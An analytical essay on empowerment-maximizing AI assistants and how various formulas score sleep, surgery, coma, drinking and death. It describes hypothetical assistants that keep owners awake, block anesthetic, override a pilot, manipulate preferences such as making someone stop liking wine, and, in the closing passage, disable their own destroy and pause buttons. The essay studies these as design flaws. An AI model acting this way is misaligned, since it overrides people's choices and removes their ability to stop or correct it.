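Sedation has by far the worst first-day score of the three treatments, the same as death, but the smallest total loss because it ends soonest. Traction has a large total loss because a moderate loss continues for six weeks. The order could change with other durations, so a score for a single day is not enough to compare treatments.

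A longer horizon can also hide these differences. If each day's choices replace those of the day before, and the outcome is the state of the world at the end of the horizon, only the last day's choices affect the score. With a horizon of 43 days, all three patients would be well again on the last day and would score 10 bits, the same as someone who had never needed treatment. The walker on the line would still score lower after losing time in the middle, because its position depends on every move and it could reach fewer places.

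A patient in traction can also act through other people. If a nurse is there to bring things or carry messages, the patient may be able to affect much more than the bed and the objects around it by speaking. At night, with nobody near enough to respond within the horizon, speaking would add little to the patient's empowerment.

A patient who needs help to breathe doesn't necessarily score zero. *Development of the Tracheostomy Well-Being Score in critically ill patients* describes a survey of 63 hospital patients who had a breathing tube through the neck and were lightly sedated or not sedated. They answered by hand, by speaking or with an eye-tracking device. The researchers included only patients who could answer, so the survey doesn't show how common this ability is, but it does show that a model should base the score on sedation and means of communication rather than on the tube.

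### Coma and other gaps of unknown length

The length of the gap was known in all these examples, but nobody can say exactly when a patient will come out of a coma. Uncertainty about the length can raise or lower the score even if the average length stays the same.

Suppose two walkers on the endless line are each in a coma with an expected length of 12 steps. The first is certain to wake after 12 steps. The second has a 50% chance of waking at once and a 50% chance of waking after 24 steps. The outcome includes the walker's position and whether it has woken.

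| Horizon | Certain to wake after 12 steps | Wakes at once or after 24 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 2.32 |
| 24 | 4.64 | 2.81 |

With a horizon of 12 steps, the first walker cannot act, while the second scores half as much as a healthy walker. With a horizon of 24 steps, the first walker has 12 steps left after waking and scores more than the second. Calculating the score therefore requires the chance of recovery at each point before the horizon, not just the average length of the coma.

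Events after the horizon don't affect the score. Suppose two patients each have a 30% chance of recovering today, and would each have 4 bits of empowerment if they did. If they don't recover today, the first will certainly recover next month and the second will die. With a horizon that ends tonight, the erasure formula gives both patients 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 bits.

If a coma is permanent, no horizon is long enough to include recovery. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) gives an example in which a person can take a pill and enter a coma they can never leave. The paper uses a goal-attainment measure instead of channel capacity, and it assumes that someone in the coma can reach exactly one goal, staying alive. Since log₂ 1 = 0, the person has zero bits of power on this measure too. The zero is appropriate if the coma is permanent and power is all that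 counts. If the patient might still wake up, treating the coma as permanent would leave out the chance of recovery, just as it would if a broken leg were treated as permanent.

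## When an assistant would oppose temporary incapacity

An assistant might try to prevent a nap or an operation, or help arrange it, depending on how it turns empowerment scores into decisions. Under the greedy rule, it opposes any step into a state where the person scores close to zero. If it adds up scores over time, it accepts a period of incapacity that leads to enough extra control later. Neither rule gives it a reason to accept incapacity that people choose for pleasure or on principle.

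### Greedy assistants

Suppose a household robot chooses actions to maximize its owner's empowerment over the next hour. At bedtime the owner is tired and scores 3 bits, but would score zero asleep, so the robot turns on the radio instead of dimming the lights. By four in the morning the owner is slow and clumsy and scores only 1 bit, but that is still more than zero, so the robot keeps the radio on. Staying awake never scores less than sleeping, however exhausted the owner becomes. If the owner falls asleep anyway, the robot tries to wake them.

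The same rule makes the robot block surgery, but only when the anesthetist picks up the syringe. It allows the appointment and the drive to the hospital because neither lowers the patient's score. It would block the anesthetic even if the patient were going to die the next day without the operation, because that death lies beyond the one-hour horizon.

A longer horizon can prevent both mistakes, since it gives the sleeper or patient time to act after waking. But, as with traction and sedation, if the horizon ends after recovery, the empowerment score may not reflect how long the incapacity lasted, so the robot might have no reason to prefer a three-hour operation to a three-day coma.

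In their proposal for human empowerment, Salge and Polani warn that a robot with a short horizon might stop a bullet or a fall into a pit, but would need a far longer one to allow for things that are bad for a person now and good for them later. They compare such things to environmental laws, which restrict what people can do today to limit later damage. They conclude that the method is best suited to short interactions with immediate consequences. They also treat it as secondary to the robot's main task, so a robot assigned to assist a surgeon would have a separate reason to help with the operation.

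In *Empowering robots for ethical behavior* (2017), a news release about this work, Salge says that people don't want to be "oppressively protected by robots" and would rather have robots that maintain their empowerment. Maintaining empowerment does rule out some oppressive protection, such as locking the owner in a padded room, which would prevent many injuries but lower the owner's score. The robot with the radio would be oppressive for a different reason, because keeping the owner awake raises the score over a short horizon.

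### Operations that pay for themselves

A cumulative assistant compares totals. Suppose a patient has 4 bits each hour without treatment. An operation would leave them with zero for 3 hours and 5 bits each hour after that. Over T hours, the totals are:

- 4T without the operation
- 5(T − 3) with it

The operation has the higher total if 5T − 15 is greater than 4T, which means the assistant must count more than 15 hours. The patient loses 12 bits during the operation and gains 1 bit per hour afterwards, so making up the loss takes 12 more hours.

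In general, if a person with B bits per hour scores zero for d hours and then has B + g, the incapacity pays for itself when

T > d × (B + g) / g

The table applies this to four treatments for a patient who starts with 4 bits.

| Treatment | Hours at zero | Bits per hour afterwards | Hours the assistant must count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation in the example | 3 | 5 | More than 15 |
| Operation with a small benefit | 3 | 4.1 | More than 123 |
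| Three days of sedation | 72 | 5 | More than 360 |
| Operation that only relieves pain | 3 | 4 | No number is enough |

An operation that only relieves pain never makes up for the empowerment lost during it, because relieving pain doesn't by itself raise the score. An assistant that maximizes cumulative empowerment would therefore oppose the operation, just as a greedy one would.

If the assistant discounts later hours instead of stopping at a fixed time, it accepts the first operation when 5γ³ is greater than 4, where γ is the discount factor per hour. This requires γ to be above 0.928, so the assistant helps at 0.95 and objects at 0.9.

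A fixed cutoff can also make the assistant's decision depend on when the operation starts. If the assistant adds up scores until midnight, it accepts the operation at 8 a.m., with 16 hours left, but opposes the same operation at 10 a.m., with 14 left. One commenter on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* raises a similar problem about money, arguing that a short cutoff makes the assistant short-sighted, a long one stops it from ever letting people spend their savings, and any fixed cutoff gives arbitrary results near the boundary.

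Counting more hours can also make an assistant favor surgery too readily. If the operation carries a risk of death e, its expected total is 5(1 − e)(T − 3). With a 15% risk, surgery still scores higher than no treatment once the assistant counts more than 51 hours. With no limit on the hours, the assistant would accept any risk below 20%. Many patients would refuse a 15% risk of death for an improvement from 4 bits to 5, but this assistant would have reason to persuade them to accept it.

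Salge and Polani also mention using the scores to find the state with the highest empowerment and plan a route to it. If the planner ignores the scores along the way, it accepts any operation that ends in a better state, whether the patient is unconscious for three hours or three years. They note that searching every state is infeasible in general.

### Sleep as maintenance

Adding up scores over time also gives an assistant a reason to let people sleep, because tired people have less control the next day. But this reason applies only as long as more sleep raises the total. The invented figures below describe someone whose control improves with sleep, but by less with each extra hour.

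| Hours of sleep | Bits per waking hour | Bits per day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.0 | 152 |
| 6 | 9.0 | 162 |
| 7 | 9.6 | 163.2 |
| 8 | 10.0 | 160 |
| 9 | 10.1 | 151.5 |

The assistant would wake this person after seven hours, although they would be more capable after eight. An eighth hour of sleep would add 0.4 bits to each of the 16 remaining waking hours, or 6.4 bits in all, but the person would lose the 9.6 bits they would have had by being awake for that hour. The assistant compares only these two amounts and doesn't count the pleasure of sleeping late.

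Suppose a drug could replace sleep altogether. Many people might welcome it if it left them fully alert, but the assistant would prefer it to any amount of sleep as long as it left the person with more than 6.8 bits per hour, because 24 × 6.8 = 163.2 bits, the highest daily total possible with sleep. At 7 bits per hour, the person would be permanently groggy and less capable all day than after five hours in bed, yet their total would rise to 168 bits.

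### Incapacity that repays nothing

Suppose someone who normally has 10 bits of empowerment per hour drinks wine at home. Their hands become less steady, and they drop to 6 bits per hour for four hours. The next morning they have 9 bits per hour for five hours, then return to normal. In total they lose 16 + 5 = 21 bits. Counting more hours doesn't reduce the loss, because none of the later hours is better than it would have been without the wine. Discounting can shrink the loss but can't turn it into a gain.

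The result can change if the person drinks with friends, who might later offer help, information or invitations that increase what the person can do. If the evening added 0.01 bits to every later hour, the gain would make up for the temporary incapacity after 2,100 hours, or about three months. A cumulative assistant could therefore allow wine at a party and oppose the same amount at home, but it would value the friends only for what they add to the person's control.

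Cannell similarly thinks that in many cases where people seem to give up empowerment, they are really converting it into another form, as when money spent on an evening out gains them social influence. Cannell accepts that some pleasures are true exceptions, such as an expensive meal eaten at home alone.

The commenter who raised the cutoff problem gives two examples of people who deliberately limit what they can do: tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean, and environmentalists who let others tie them to a tree. Cannell replies that the tourists gain knowledge and a good story to tell. This reply is plausible for the tourists but less so for the protesters, who may gain little control for themselves even if they save the tree. People sometimes accept incapacity for the sake of something outside their own lives, and an assistant that maximizes only their empowerment would count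 that as a loss.

### A blocked hallway and a hovering spacecraft

The closest experiment to these cases is in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021), which trained an assistant to help a partner in a simulated grid without telling it the partner's goal. The assistant tried to maximize the partner's "choice", a measure based on the states the partner could reach within a time horizon. In a deterministic world, this measure is closely related to channel capacity.

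In one scenario, the partner's reward is at the end of a dead-end hallway. The partner can reach fewer squares from inside the hallway, and the assistant can block its way. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps and discount factors of 0.1 and 0.7. They ran each setup ten times, with the same outcome every time.

The assistant blocked the hallway when it used a short horizon and the higher discount factor, but let the partner through when the horizon was long enough for the partner to get back from the hallway to the open area. Going in then no longer looked like a loss of options. In this small grid, a horizon of 12 steps was effectively unlimited.

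With a discount factor of 0.7, a loss three steps ahead keeps 34% of its weight, so preventing it can be worth some effort now. With a factor of 0.1, it keeps only 0.1%, and the assistant has almost no reason to act early. Giving more weight to the future can therefore make an assistant more obstructive if each score covers only a few steps. Unlike the surgical patient, who had more control afterwards, the partner in the hallway gains only a reward, which the choice score doesn't include.

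Franzmeyer and colleagues also tried the empowerment estimate from *AvE* in the same scenario and found the reverse pattern. The assistant using that estimate left the hallway open at horizons of one and two steps but blocked it at three or more. A longer horizon therefore does not reliably fix the problem for every way of estimating empowerment.

The partner in the hallway can still move and can leave at any time. The experiment shows an assistant keeping its partner out of a place with few options, but it doesn't include a partner who temporarily loses all control.

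*AvE* reports a related problem in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player has to land a spacecraft. A software copilot shared the controls, and its reward included a bonus for the player's empowerment. When the bonus had a small weight of 0.001, players succeeded significantly more often than with a copilot that had no bonus, and they found the game easier. Their sense of control was slightly higher on average, but the difference wasn't significant. When the weight was too high, the copilot tended to override the player and hover. A craft in the air can still go in many directions, while one on the ground has few options left, so the bonus favored staying in the air even though the player wanted to land.

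### The dispute over long-term empowerment

Cannell replies that hovering maximizes only short-term empowerment. In a more realistic version, the craft would run out of fuel and crash, while a pilot who landed safely could go on living for years. An assistant that looked far enough ahead would therefore help with the landing.

*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* and Cannell's replies to its readers apply the same reasoning to human goals in general. Let V(wₜ) be how much a person values the state of the world at time t, and P(wₜ) be how much power they have in it. Cannell argues that as the discount factor β approaches 1, a plan that maximizes the first of these sums also comes close to maximizing the second:

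- P(w₀) + βP(w₁) + β²P(w₂) + …
- V(w₀) + βV(w₁) + β²V(w₂) + …

The argument is meant to hold for a wide range of values V, because health, knowledge and money help with almost any distant goal. Cannell accepts that it fails for some values, such as those of a person who wants to die. The argument works well for an operation that restores a patient's health, since the patient will probably want to use that health for something.

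In another exchange, a critic pointed out that people often accept restrictions for their own safety, such as a fence at the top of a staircase. Cannell answered that the fence can increase empowerment because death and disability reduce it so much. The critic replied that someone who never made mistakes wouldn't need a fence, so the assistant must have a model of human mistakes. Cannell disagreed, arguing that if a child doesn't understand what the fence is for, the assistant should calculate the child's empowerment with its own better model of the world rather than the child's.

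This is a good answer to the child's ignorance about stairs. But for a child who can walk steadily, the fence only removes an option, like the fence at the cliff edge. The fence raises the total if the assistant also predicts that the child may step off the edge, which requires some model of the child's mistakes, as the critic said.

The same approach would let an assistant put a protesting child to bed, because it can predict the effects of too little sleep. It would also let an assistant overrule an adult who wants a drink. Better predictions would help the assistant estimate how much control the adult will lose, but not whether the drink is worth that loss to them.

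Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes this kind of objection in a comment on Cannell's essay. Cannell had written that drives such as curiosity, social status and even fun can be derived from empowerment. Byrnes says this could mean either that people want empowerment and learn that fun is a way to get it, or that evolution made people want fun because fun tended to lead to empowerment. He accepts the second reading and rejects the first, because people and animals play long before they could know that play will be useful. People therefore want fun, and want to avoid suffering, for their own sake, and an assistant that sought empowerment would pursue different things for them than they want for themselves.

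Cannell replies that he mostly intended the second meaning. Evolution could only approximate something as complex as empowerment, and fun and curiosity are among the approximations. But this reply supports Byrnes's conclusion, because if evolution gave people a desire for fun, they still want it on an evening that doesn't increase their control.

Byrnes also asks how the formula would distinguish between an AI that spends Monday collecting resources to hand over on Tuesday and one that spends Monday brainwashing the person to be hungrier for power. Both could leave the person with more power from Tuesday onward. Cannell answers that an AI more capable than humans would get better results by creating the wealth itself. That may be true, but however much wealth the assistant creates, an evening of wine still lowers the drinker's score by 21 bits, and the assistant could avoid that loss by making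 the drinker stop liking wine.

The two largely agree about what a pure empowerment maximizer would do. Cannell concedes that it would always choose long-term empowerment over a short-term pleasure, and suggests two remedies. The first is to give the assistant the same discount rate as the person. This could help with a meal that costs money, because the lost savings would count for less, but the meal itself would still add nothing to the score. The second is to use learned human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term, which could give the wine a positive value. Cannell expects short-term values to be easier to learn than long-term ones, but acknowledges that he did not investigate this much in the essay.

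The second remedy is more promising, but it would require the assistant to work out what a person wants, which it could otherwise avoid. To judge whether a drink or a lazy morning is worth the lost control, the assistant would have to learn how much the person enjoys it.

### Assistants trained on empowerment in 2025 and 2026

Recent assistants trained on empowerment are too limited to show how one would treat a sleeping person. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants in simulated grids that contain a user and a bystander. Each simulated person has a position and a goal, and when they reach the goal, a new one appears elsewhere. The assistant moves boxes that may be in their way, and it learns to maximize the discounted sum of the user's effective empowerment over time.

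Yang and colleagues found that the bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the environments, depending on the conditions. Their real-world parallel is a nurse's robot that gets in a patient's way. The simulated people can lose control when a box or another agent obstructs them, but they cannot get tired, be injured or fall asleep.

If an assistant trained on effective empowerment worked with real people, it could have a reason to disturb those who were only resting. A person who predictably spends every Sunday afternoon in a deckchair would have high channel capacity but very low effective empowerment.

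The language-model assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* helps people write computer programs. Its training data consist of 4,138 examples of Python code from Codeforces, a programming competition site. The training method, called Empower, has these steps:

1. It takes a program that a person has already written and splits it at some point.
2. A language model estimates how predictable the following text is.
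3. The method selects the longest continuation whose cumulative probability stays above a threshold.
4. The assistant learns to write that continuation and then stop.

Predictable text carries little information about the programmer's choices, so it has low empowerment. When the assistant writes it, the programmer gets to the next real decision sooner. Under certain assumptions, the method computes an approximate upper bound on each continuation's empowerment.

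The calculation covers only text, so the method has nothing to score when a programmer falls asleep and stops typing. The underlying language model was probably trained on a great deal of text about sleep and surgery, but this objective doesn't use what it learned to estimate what the programmer will be able to do tomorrow. The assistant can also act only by writing code, so it has no other way to keep the programmer awake.

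The characters in the earlier Overcooked and dungeon experiments never needed sleep either. The predictions about the bedside radio, the operation and the groggy drug user are therefore based on the formulas and invented scores. The hallway and Lunar Lander experiments support one part of the reasoning, that software can keep someone out of a state they want to enter because they would have few options there.

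Researchers could test this more directly in a grid simulation, without modelling a realistic human body. The simulated person would need sleep to keep moving at full speed, and the assistant would be able to wake them. Researchers could then vary the horizon and the discount factor and record how much sleep the assistant allows.

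## Formulas that count sleep as a delay

With a fixed horizon, a person who won't wake before the horizon ends scores zero. Several formulas avoid this by using an infinite horizon, so sleep only delays what the person can do. How much sleep lowers the score then depends mainly on a discount factor that the designer chooses.

### Discounting instead of a fixed horizon

The assistant in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* maximizes the expected value of

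I(A₀; S⁺ | s₀) + γ I(A₁; S⁺ | s₁) + γ² I(A₂; S⁺ | s₂) + …

Each term is the mutual information between what the person does at one step and a later state of the world, S⁺. The formula picks the time of that later state at random, by counting forward from the action and stopping at each step with probability 1 − γ. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 per hour, the later state is 100 hours ahead on average, and it can fall at any future hour.

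If the person sleeps for the first d steps, the first d terms are zero. When every waking step is worth the same amount, the remaining terms add up to γᵈ times the original total.

Ji and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, put the random stopping time inside the channel capacity itself. The input is a "skill", a whole way of behaving that can respond to events, and the output is the state at the random time. Sleep reduces this score by the same factor. The random time falls during the sleep with probability 1 − γᵈ, and the state then shows only that the person is asleep. The erasure formula therefore gives

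E(asleep) = γᵈ × E(awake)

The score is a little lower if the model doesn't distinguish sleeping from something a waking person might choose to do, such as lying still. The table gives the share of the waking score that remains at the start of three kinds of incapacity.

| Discount factor per hour | Average look-ahead | 3-hour operation | 8 hours of sleep | 3 days of sedation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
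| 0.9 | About 10 hours | 73% | 43% | 0.05% |
| 0.99 | About 100 hours | 97% | 92% | 48% |
| 0.999 | About 1,000 hours | 99.7% | 99% | 93% |

Death leaves 0% of the score in every row. The length of a step matters as much as the factor. If 0.99 applies to each minute instead of each hour, only 0.8% remains at the start of a night's sleep.

Discounting also gives different scores to the two coma patients who score the same with a horizon ending tonight. Each has a 30% chance of recovering today, which would give them 4 bits. Otherwise, the first recovers in a month and the second dies. With a discount factor of 0.999 per hour, a month's delay leaves 49% of the score, so the first patient scores (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.49) × 4 = 2.6 bits and the second scores 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 bits.

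Counting a restriction as a delay doesn't help when people choose one that lasts. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has far fewer vacation options. An assistant that maximized the family's empowerment might interfere with that decision. Parenthood lasts for years, so only an extremely patient assistant would treat the lost options as a delay, and even then it would need to expect the family to have greater control afterwards.

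In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to maximize their own empowerment, measured as a discounted sum of estimated channel capacities, in Crafter, a survival game with 17 actions. Early in training, the agents learned to build houses at night, when enemies appear. The researchers counted only the agent's inventory as the outcome. They left out health, hunger and thirst because an agent could otherwise gain empowerment by learning to set these precisely, for instance by lowering its own health. The score therefore rewarded staying alive only because it let the agent keep collecting and making things. The experiment suggests that a discounted score can lead an agent to prepare for a dangerous night, but the agents were protecting themselves, not a sleeping person.

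### Scoring only at decisions, or once a day

A designer could instead leave out the times when a person isn't deciding anything. The coding assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* does something similar by writing the predictable text and stopping where the programmer has a real choice. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to another assistant 78% of the time, accepted its suggestions 31% more often, and later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. This is good evidence that people who are awake and working like to get control back at decision points.

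A designer could extend the idea to a whole life by averaging a person's empowerment over the moments when they make a decision. Someone who has 10 bits in each of 16 waking hours averages 10 bits, however long they sleep. An operation under anesthesia does not affect the average either, because an unconscious patient makes no decisions.

An assistant could raise this average by sedating a person when their score is low. Suppose the person scores 10 bits per hour for eight hours of the day and 6 bits per hour for another eight, which averages 8. Sedating them through the second eight hours would raise the average to 10. Adding up the scores instead would prevent this, but every hour of sleep would again count as a loss. A dead person has no decisions to average over, so the designer has to supply a score for death separately.

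Much also depends on how the assistant recognizes a decision. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* uses predictability, which works for routine code. A patient who has refused the same drug every morning for a year is also predictable, but would still want to be asked.

A formula can also give one score to each day. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues measure empowerment in bits per window, where a window is a fixed number of steps in which the person pursues a single goal. If a window lasts 24 hours, a person doesn't score zero just because they are asleep when it begins. When an assistant compares two plans that both include eight hours of sleep, the sleep lowers both scores and has little effect on the choice. If the formula treats the whole path as the outcome, though, a plan with less sleep still scores higher.

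Two people can have the same daily score even if they lost control at different times and for different reasons. Suppose each waking hour adds 10 bits to the score and each unconscious hour adds none. Someone who sleeps for eight hours has 160 bits for the day, as does someone who is drugged by a stranger for eight hours in the afternoon and then stays up all night.

A daily window can also hide a death. Suppose the window runs from 7 a.m. to 7 a.m., and a person dies at 11 p.m., when they would have gone to sleep. They made the same choices that day as if they had lived, so the day's score is the same. The death doesn't affect the score until the next day. A designer who uses daily windows therefore has to add up the scores of many days, and must again decide how much later days count.

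### Power as the ability to attain goals

Heitzig and Potham replace channel capacity with a person's chances of attaining goals. Their assistant has a list of goals people might have, but doesn't try to work out which one a particular person has. Each goal is a set of states of the world, such as all the states in which the kitchen is clean.

In an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a robot can give someone either a board of seven switches that affect nothing they could want or an interface that lets them attain any one of four goals. Over three steps, the board gives 9 bits of empowerment and the interface gives 3.70. A robot that maximized empowerment would choose the board, and the person could then attain none of the four goals.

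Heitzig and Potham's calculation starts with capability, written C(s, g), for each goal g in the current state s:

- If the goal already holds, C is 1.
- If it doesn't hold and the world has reached a final state, C is 0.
- Otherwise, C is γ times the expected capability in the next state.

Capability is therefore a discounted probability of success. A goal the person is certain to reach in k steps has a capability of γᵏ. The assistant calculates capability from a model of what the person would do if they wanted that goal, including their mistakes.

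Individual power, in bits, combines the capabilities for all the goals:

I(s) = log₂ [sum over g of C(s, g)^ζ]

Someone who can attain any one of k goals immediately and with certainty has log₂ k bits, as with empowerment. The exponent ζ, which must be greater than 1, favors reliable success. With ζ = 2, a person who can choose between two certain results has 1 bit. If they can choose only between two coin tosses with four different possible results, each result has a capability of 1/2. The sum of the squared capabilities is 4 × 1/4 = 1, so the person has 0 bits. Channel capacity is 1 bit in both cases.

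*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, the 2025 version of the proposal, tested the objective in a small simulated grid where a locked door kept a person from their goal. The robot didn't know the goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The test supports the claim that the measure can produce helpful behavior, but the person never lost any of their own abilities.

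### What a night's sleep costs

The following calculation uses only Heitzig and Potham's formula, but the calculation is not theirs. Suppose a person sleeps for d steps and wakes up with the same opportunities as before.

1. Each goal that doesn't hold yet now takes d steps longer, so its capability falls from C to γᵈC.
2. Raising this to the power ζ multiplies each term in the sum by γ^(dζ).
3. The factor is the same for every such goal, so it multiplies the whole sum.
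4. Taking the logarithm turns the factor into a subtraction, and individual power falls by about

d × ζ × log₂(1/γ)

With γ = 0.99 per hour, ζ = 2 and eight hours of sleep, the formula gives 8 × 2 × 0.0145 = 0.23 bits. The table applies it to longer and shorter gaps.

| Gap in control | Bits lost at γ = 0.99 per hour | Bits lost at γ = 0.999 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 3-hour operation | 0.09 | 0.01 |
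| 8 hours of sleep | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| 3 days of sedation | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| 30-day coma | 20.9 | 2.1 |

The loss doesn't depend on how much power the person has. Someone with 10 bits and someone with 2 bits both lose about 0.23 bits at the start of a night. Under discounted empowerment with the same factor, they would lose 0.77 and 0.15 bits.

The result is approximate for two reasons. Sleep can't delay a goal that already holds, so the true loss is slightly smaller. If one goal holds and the person could attain 15 others almost at once, the loss from a night's sleep is 0.22 bits. But sleep can remove a goal that has a deadline instead of postponing it. For example, a person who sleeps through the last train can't catch it in the morning.

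The 30-day coma shows why γ needs to be chosen with care. At 0.99 per hour, a patient who is certain to recover in a month loses 20.9 bits, which is more than many simple models would give a healthy person. The patient's remaining power is then close to that of someone who will never wake. The grid simulation also used 0.99, but applied it to each move. If a household robot applied it to each minute, a person would lose 13.9 bits during a night's sleep.

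Heitzig and Potham require individual power to have a property they call delay invariance. If a person has more power in one situation than in another, that must remain true when the same discount applies to every capability in both. An assistant can therefore rank two treatments that each need three hours of anesthesia by what the patient will be able to do afterwards.

### What a dead person scores

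The two versions of the measure treat death differently. In the 2025 version, every possible course of events must fulfill at least one goal on the list. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* gives two results for a person who has no influence, in a world where each outcome fulfills exactly one of k goals:

- If the outcome is certain, one goal has a capability of 1 and the rest have 0. The person has log₂ 1 = 0 bits.
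- If every goal is equally likely whatever the person does, each has a capability of 1/k. With ζ = 2, the sum is k × (1/k)² = 1/k, and the person has −log₂ k bits.

A dead person has no influence, so with 16 goals their score can be anywhere from 0 to −4 bits, depending on how predictable the world is without them. Death may make the outcome certain if the goals are about where the person is, but not if they are about the weather.

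This can rank a dead person above a living one. Suppose someone in a chaotic place can attain each of 16 goals with 20% probability if they try. This is much better than the 6% they would get by chance, but the sum is 16 × 0.04 = 0.64, so they have −0.64 bits. A dead person in a predictable world has 0 bits.

The 2026 version prevents negative scores with a rule called coverage, which requires every state of the world to belong to at least one goal. At least one goal then always holds and has a capability of 1, so individual power can't fall below zero. A dead person scores zero if one goal holds and no other can ever come about.

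But the world usually goes on after a person dies, and a goal has a positive capability whenever it has some chance of coming about, no matter who brings it about. If one of the possible goals is that a town gets a new library, and other people are certain to open it soon, a dead resident gets nearly full credit.

Heitzig and Potham describe another option in an appendix, where every future state counts as a separate goal. Power then follows a recursive formula:

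2^I(s) = 1 + γ^ζ × sum over s′ of p(s′)^ζ × 2^I(s′)

Here p(s′) is the probability of reaching the next state s′ if the person is trying to reach it. Trying makes no difference for a dead person, but in a completely predictable world that lasts a very long time, they still get credit for each state as it arrives. The table compares the scores a dead person can get. The last row uses γ = 0.99, and the two rows before it use no discount.

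| Measure | Predictable world | Unpredictable world |
|---|---|---|
| Channel capacity | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 version, 16 goals | 0 | −4 |
| 2026 version, one goal that already holds and 16 others | 1 | 0.09 |
| 2026 appendix, one next state or 16 equally likely ones | 5.65 | 0.09 |

Living people with real choices still score much higher than dead people. Over ten steps of the recursive formula, a person who can choose between two next states at each step scores 10.7 bits, while a dead person in a predictable world scores 3.3. But death no longer scores zero, and a designer who wants it to would have to subtract the score that would have resulted without the person.

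Ruiz-Serra and colleagues leave coverage out of their version of the measure. If no goal can come about within the window, individual power is minus infinity. Death would therefore score worse than any finite loss, but so would being certain to sleep through the whole window when all of one's goals require being awake.

### How drunken judgment enters the score

Unlike channel capacity, individual power falls even when drunkenness affects only a person's choices. For the five people at the elevator buttons, with ζ = 2 and each elevator as one goal, the results are:

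- The sober person has 1 bit.
- The person whose hand slips 11% of the time and the one who chooses wrongly 11% of the time both have 0.66 bits.
- The person who always presses the left button has 0 bits, because they can attain only one of the goals.
- The person who always mixes up the buttons attains neither goal. Without coverage, their score is minus infinity.

The next table applies the measure to the earlier example in which alcohol lowered β from 3 to 1. The parameter β sets how strongly a person favors the right action.

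| Options | Channel capacity, sober or drunk | Individual power, sober | Individual power, drunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| 19 | 4.25 | 2.40 | −1.61 |

Heitzig and Potham suggest that an assistant could estimate β by observing the person, and that β could vary with the person's state. The assistant would then have a reason to steer people toward states in which they choose well, which can favor sleep despite the delay. Suppose tiredness also reduces β to 1, and the person can choose between two options now or after eight hours of sleep. Choosing now gives them 0.10 bits. Sleeping first gives them 0.86 − 0.23 = 0.63 bits, so an assistant that compared only these two scores would encourage them to sleep first.

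The assistant opposes a drink for the same reason, since individual power, like empowerment, has no term for enjoyment. An evening of drinking with friends could be one of the listed goals, but it would count no more than any other goal the person could attain just as reliably.

### Adding up people and moments

An assistant that serves several people needs to combine their scores. Heitzig and Potham define the present power of a group as

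P(s) = −log₂ [sum over people of 2^(−ξI)]

where I is each person's individual power and ξ is a positive number that sets how strongly the formula protects the least powerful. With ξ = 1, it protects a person's last bit. Suppose two people have 1 bit each. The sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If one of them drops to 0 bits, that person alone contributes 1, and the other always contributes something more than zero. No gain for the second person can make up for the first person's loss.

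A larger ξ extends this protection. Heitzig and Potham prove that gains for up to 2^ξ − 1 other people (seven when ξ = 3), each starting with 1 bit, can't compensate for one person losing their last bit.

This corrects a problem with adding up empowerment scores, where the death of someone with 1 bit lowered the total only as much as the loss of a lamp for someone with 10 bits. With ξ = 1 and death scored as zero, the death adds 1/2 to the sum and the loss of the lamp adds 1/1,024, so the death counts 512 times as much.

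The assistant then combines the group's power at successive moments into long-term power:

L = −log₂ E[(2^(−ηP₀) + γᵣ 2^(−ηP₁) + γᵣ² 2^(−ηP₂) + …)^ρ]

The discount factor γᵣ sets how heavily the assistant weights later moments, ρ sets how strongly it penalizes uncertainty, and the exponent η sets how strongly it penalizes unequal power over time. Low values of P contribute most to the sum, so a short period of very low power can outweigh a long period of high power.

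This is harmless if the assistant scores a sleeper with the delay formula, because the sleeper's power hardly changes, but it is a serious problem if the assistant measures power moment by moment and gives a sleeper zero. For someone who has 10 bits for 16 waking hours and 0 bits for 8 hours of sleep, the table gives the constant power that would count the same over 24 hours, ignoring discounting within the day.

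| How the assistant combines the hours | Equivalent constant power in bits |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 6.67 |
| η = 1 | 1.58 |
| η = 2 | 0.79 |

With η = 1, an assistant would rather keep the person awake day and night with 2 bits than let them sleep and have 10 bits the next day. Under the delay formula, the option with sleep would count as a constant 9.95 bits. Recognizing that a sleeper will wake up therefore matters more when the assistant is averse to inequality over time.

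A moment-by-moment score can affect when couples sleep. If two people sleep during the same eight hours, both have zero power at once. If η is greater than 1, the assistant prefers that they sleep in shifts, which spreads the zeros out. It prefers a lower sum for the day, and with η = 1.1, the value in the grid simulation, that sum is 17.2 if they sleep at the same time and 16.0 if they sleep in shifts.

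Heitzig and Potham describe an alternative that would remove this effect. It first combines each person's power across their lifetime and then combines the results across people, so two people asleep at the same time count no worse than two people asleep at different times. Their reasons for not choosing it are mostly practical, such as wanting to be able to measure the whole population's present power. If sleepers scored zero, sleep would still lower each person's total.

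The closest case that Heitzig and Potham analyze formally is a pause in a robot's help. A person relies on a robot that has a pause button and a destroy button, and the robot can disable either one. Pausing the robot lowers the person's power until they restart it, while destroying it lowers their power permanently. In one set of calculations, the person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot then disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button working if the person's chance of pressing destroy is more than negligible and their chance of pressing pause is below about 1 in 11 per step. A robot with this objective can therefore allow a temporary loss of power while preventing a permanent one, but it would disable both buttons if the person were likely to pause it more often.

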